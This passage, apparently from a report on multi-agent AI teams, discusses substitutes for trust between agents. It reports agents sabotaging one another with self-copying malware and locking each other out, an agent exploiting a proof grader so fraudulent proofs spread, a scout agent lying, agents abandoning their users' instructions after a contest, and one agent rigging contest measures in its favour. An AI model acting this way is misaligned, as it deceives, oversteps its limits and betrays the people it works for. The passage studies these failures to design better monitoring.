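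### What can replace costly trust

Operators already have several ways to reduce how much agents need to check each other. One is to build the whole team from copies of one model. This seems to remove any conflict of interest, but in a test by Anthropic, the agents' instructions mattered more than their shared weights, as with relatedness in section 3. Anthropic told three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling any of them about the others. They soon began to sabotage one another, some with self-copying malware. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement.

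Copies with the same goal still make the same mistakes. When 30 agents started a software project at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their version of the code. Suppose an agent gets one figure in ten wrong. A checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's might miss one error in ten, which leaves 1% of the figures wrong, while a copy of the agent might miss half of the errors, which leaves 5% wrong. Anderson therefore recommends monitors from a different family of models.

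Shared records spare agents from remembering everything themselves. The first attempts at the Fermat proof failed because agents lost track of the project, and a platform that listed the pieces still unproved solved this. The later team of 1,000 used an ordinary database to claim tasks and leave notes. Since a computer checked every proof, an agent could use another agent's result without trusting its author. Few kinds of work have such a reliable test, and even this one depends on how people set it up. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm in which an agent found a gap in the proof grader. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs to a shared library, so other agents looking for good methods found fraudulent ones. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

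A record also doesn't help against a source that lies about something nobody has tested. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made decisions using overlapping reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could have noticed that the reports contradicted each other. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's decisions stayed about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Simply making the weaker models more suspicious could backfire, because in the job-candidate test they needed to give more weight to a lone source.

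A leader that assigns the work can remove much of the need to negotiate. The Fermat team had one lead and 999 helpers. Agents may also appoint a leader unprompted, as in Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), where 50 agents in a Minecraft world sent their requests to whichever agent came first in the directory. But the team then depends on its leader, and *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) warns that a lead can become a bottleneck, invent facts or crash. It proposes a shared plan that the agents update themselves. Teams with such a plan used fewer tokens and messages than teams with other common designs, overwrote each other's files less and were more accurate.

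All these substitutes are easiest to arrange when one company owns the whole team, because it can choose the models, run the database and appoint the lead. When agents have different owners, no one has authority over all of them, and Anthropic notes that they currently enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. In several of the disputes over programming languages, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest they devised themselves, to see whose version ran best. The losers gave up, abandoning their own users' instructions. Before proposing such a contest, one agent had looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. An owner would therefore have to check how the others had chosen the test before agreeing to be bound by the result.
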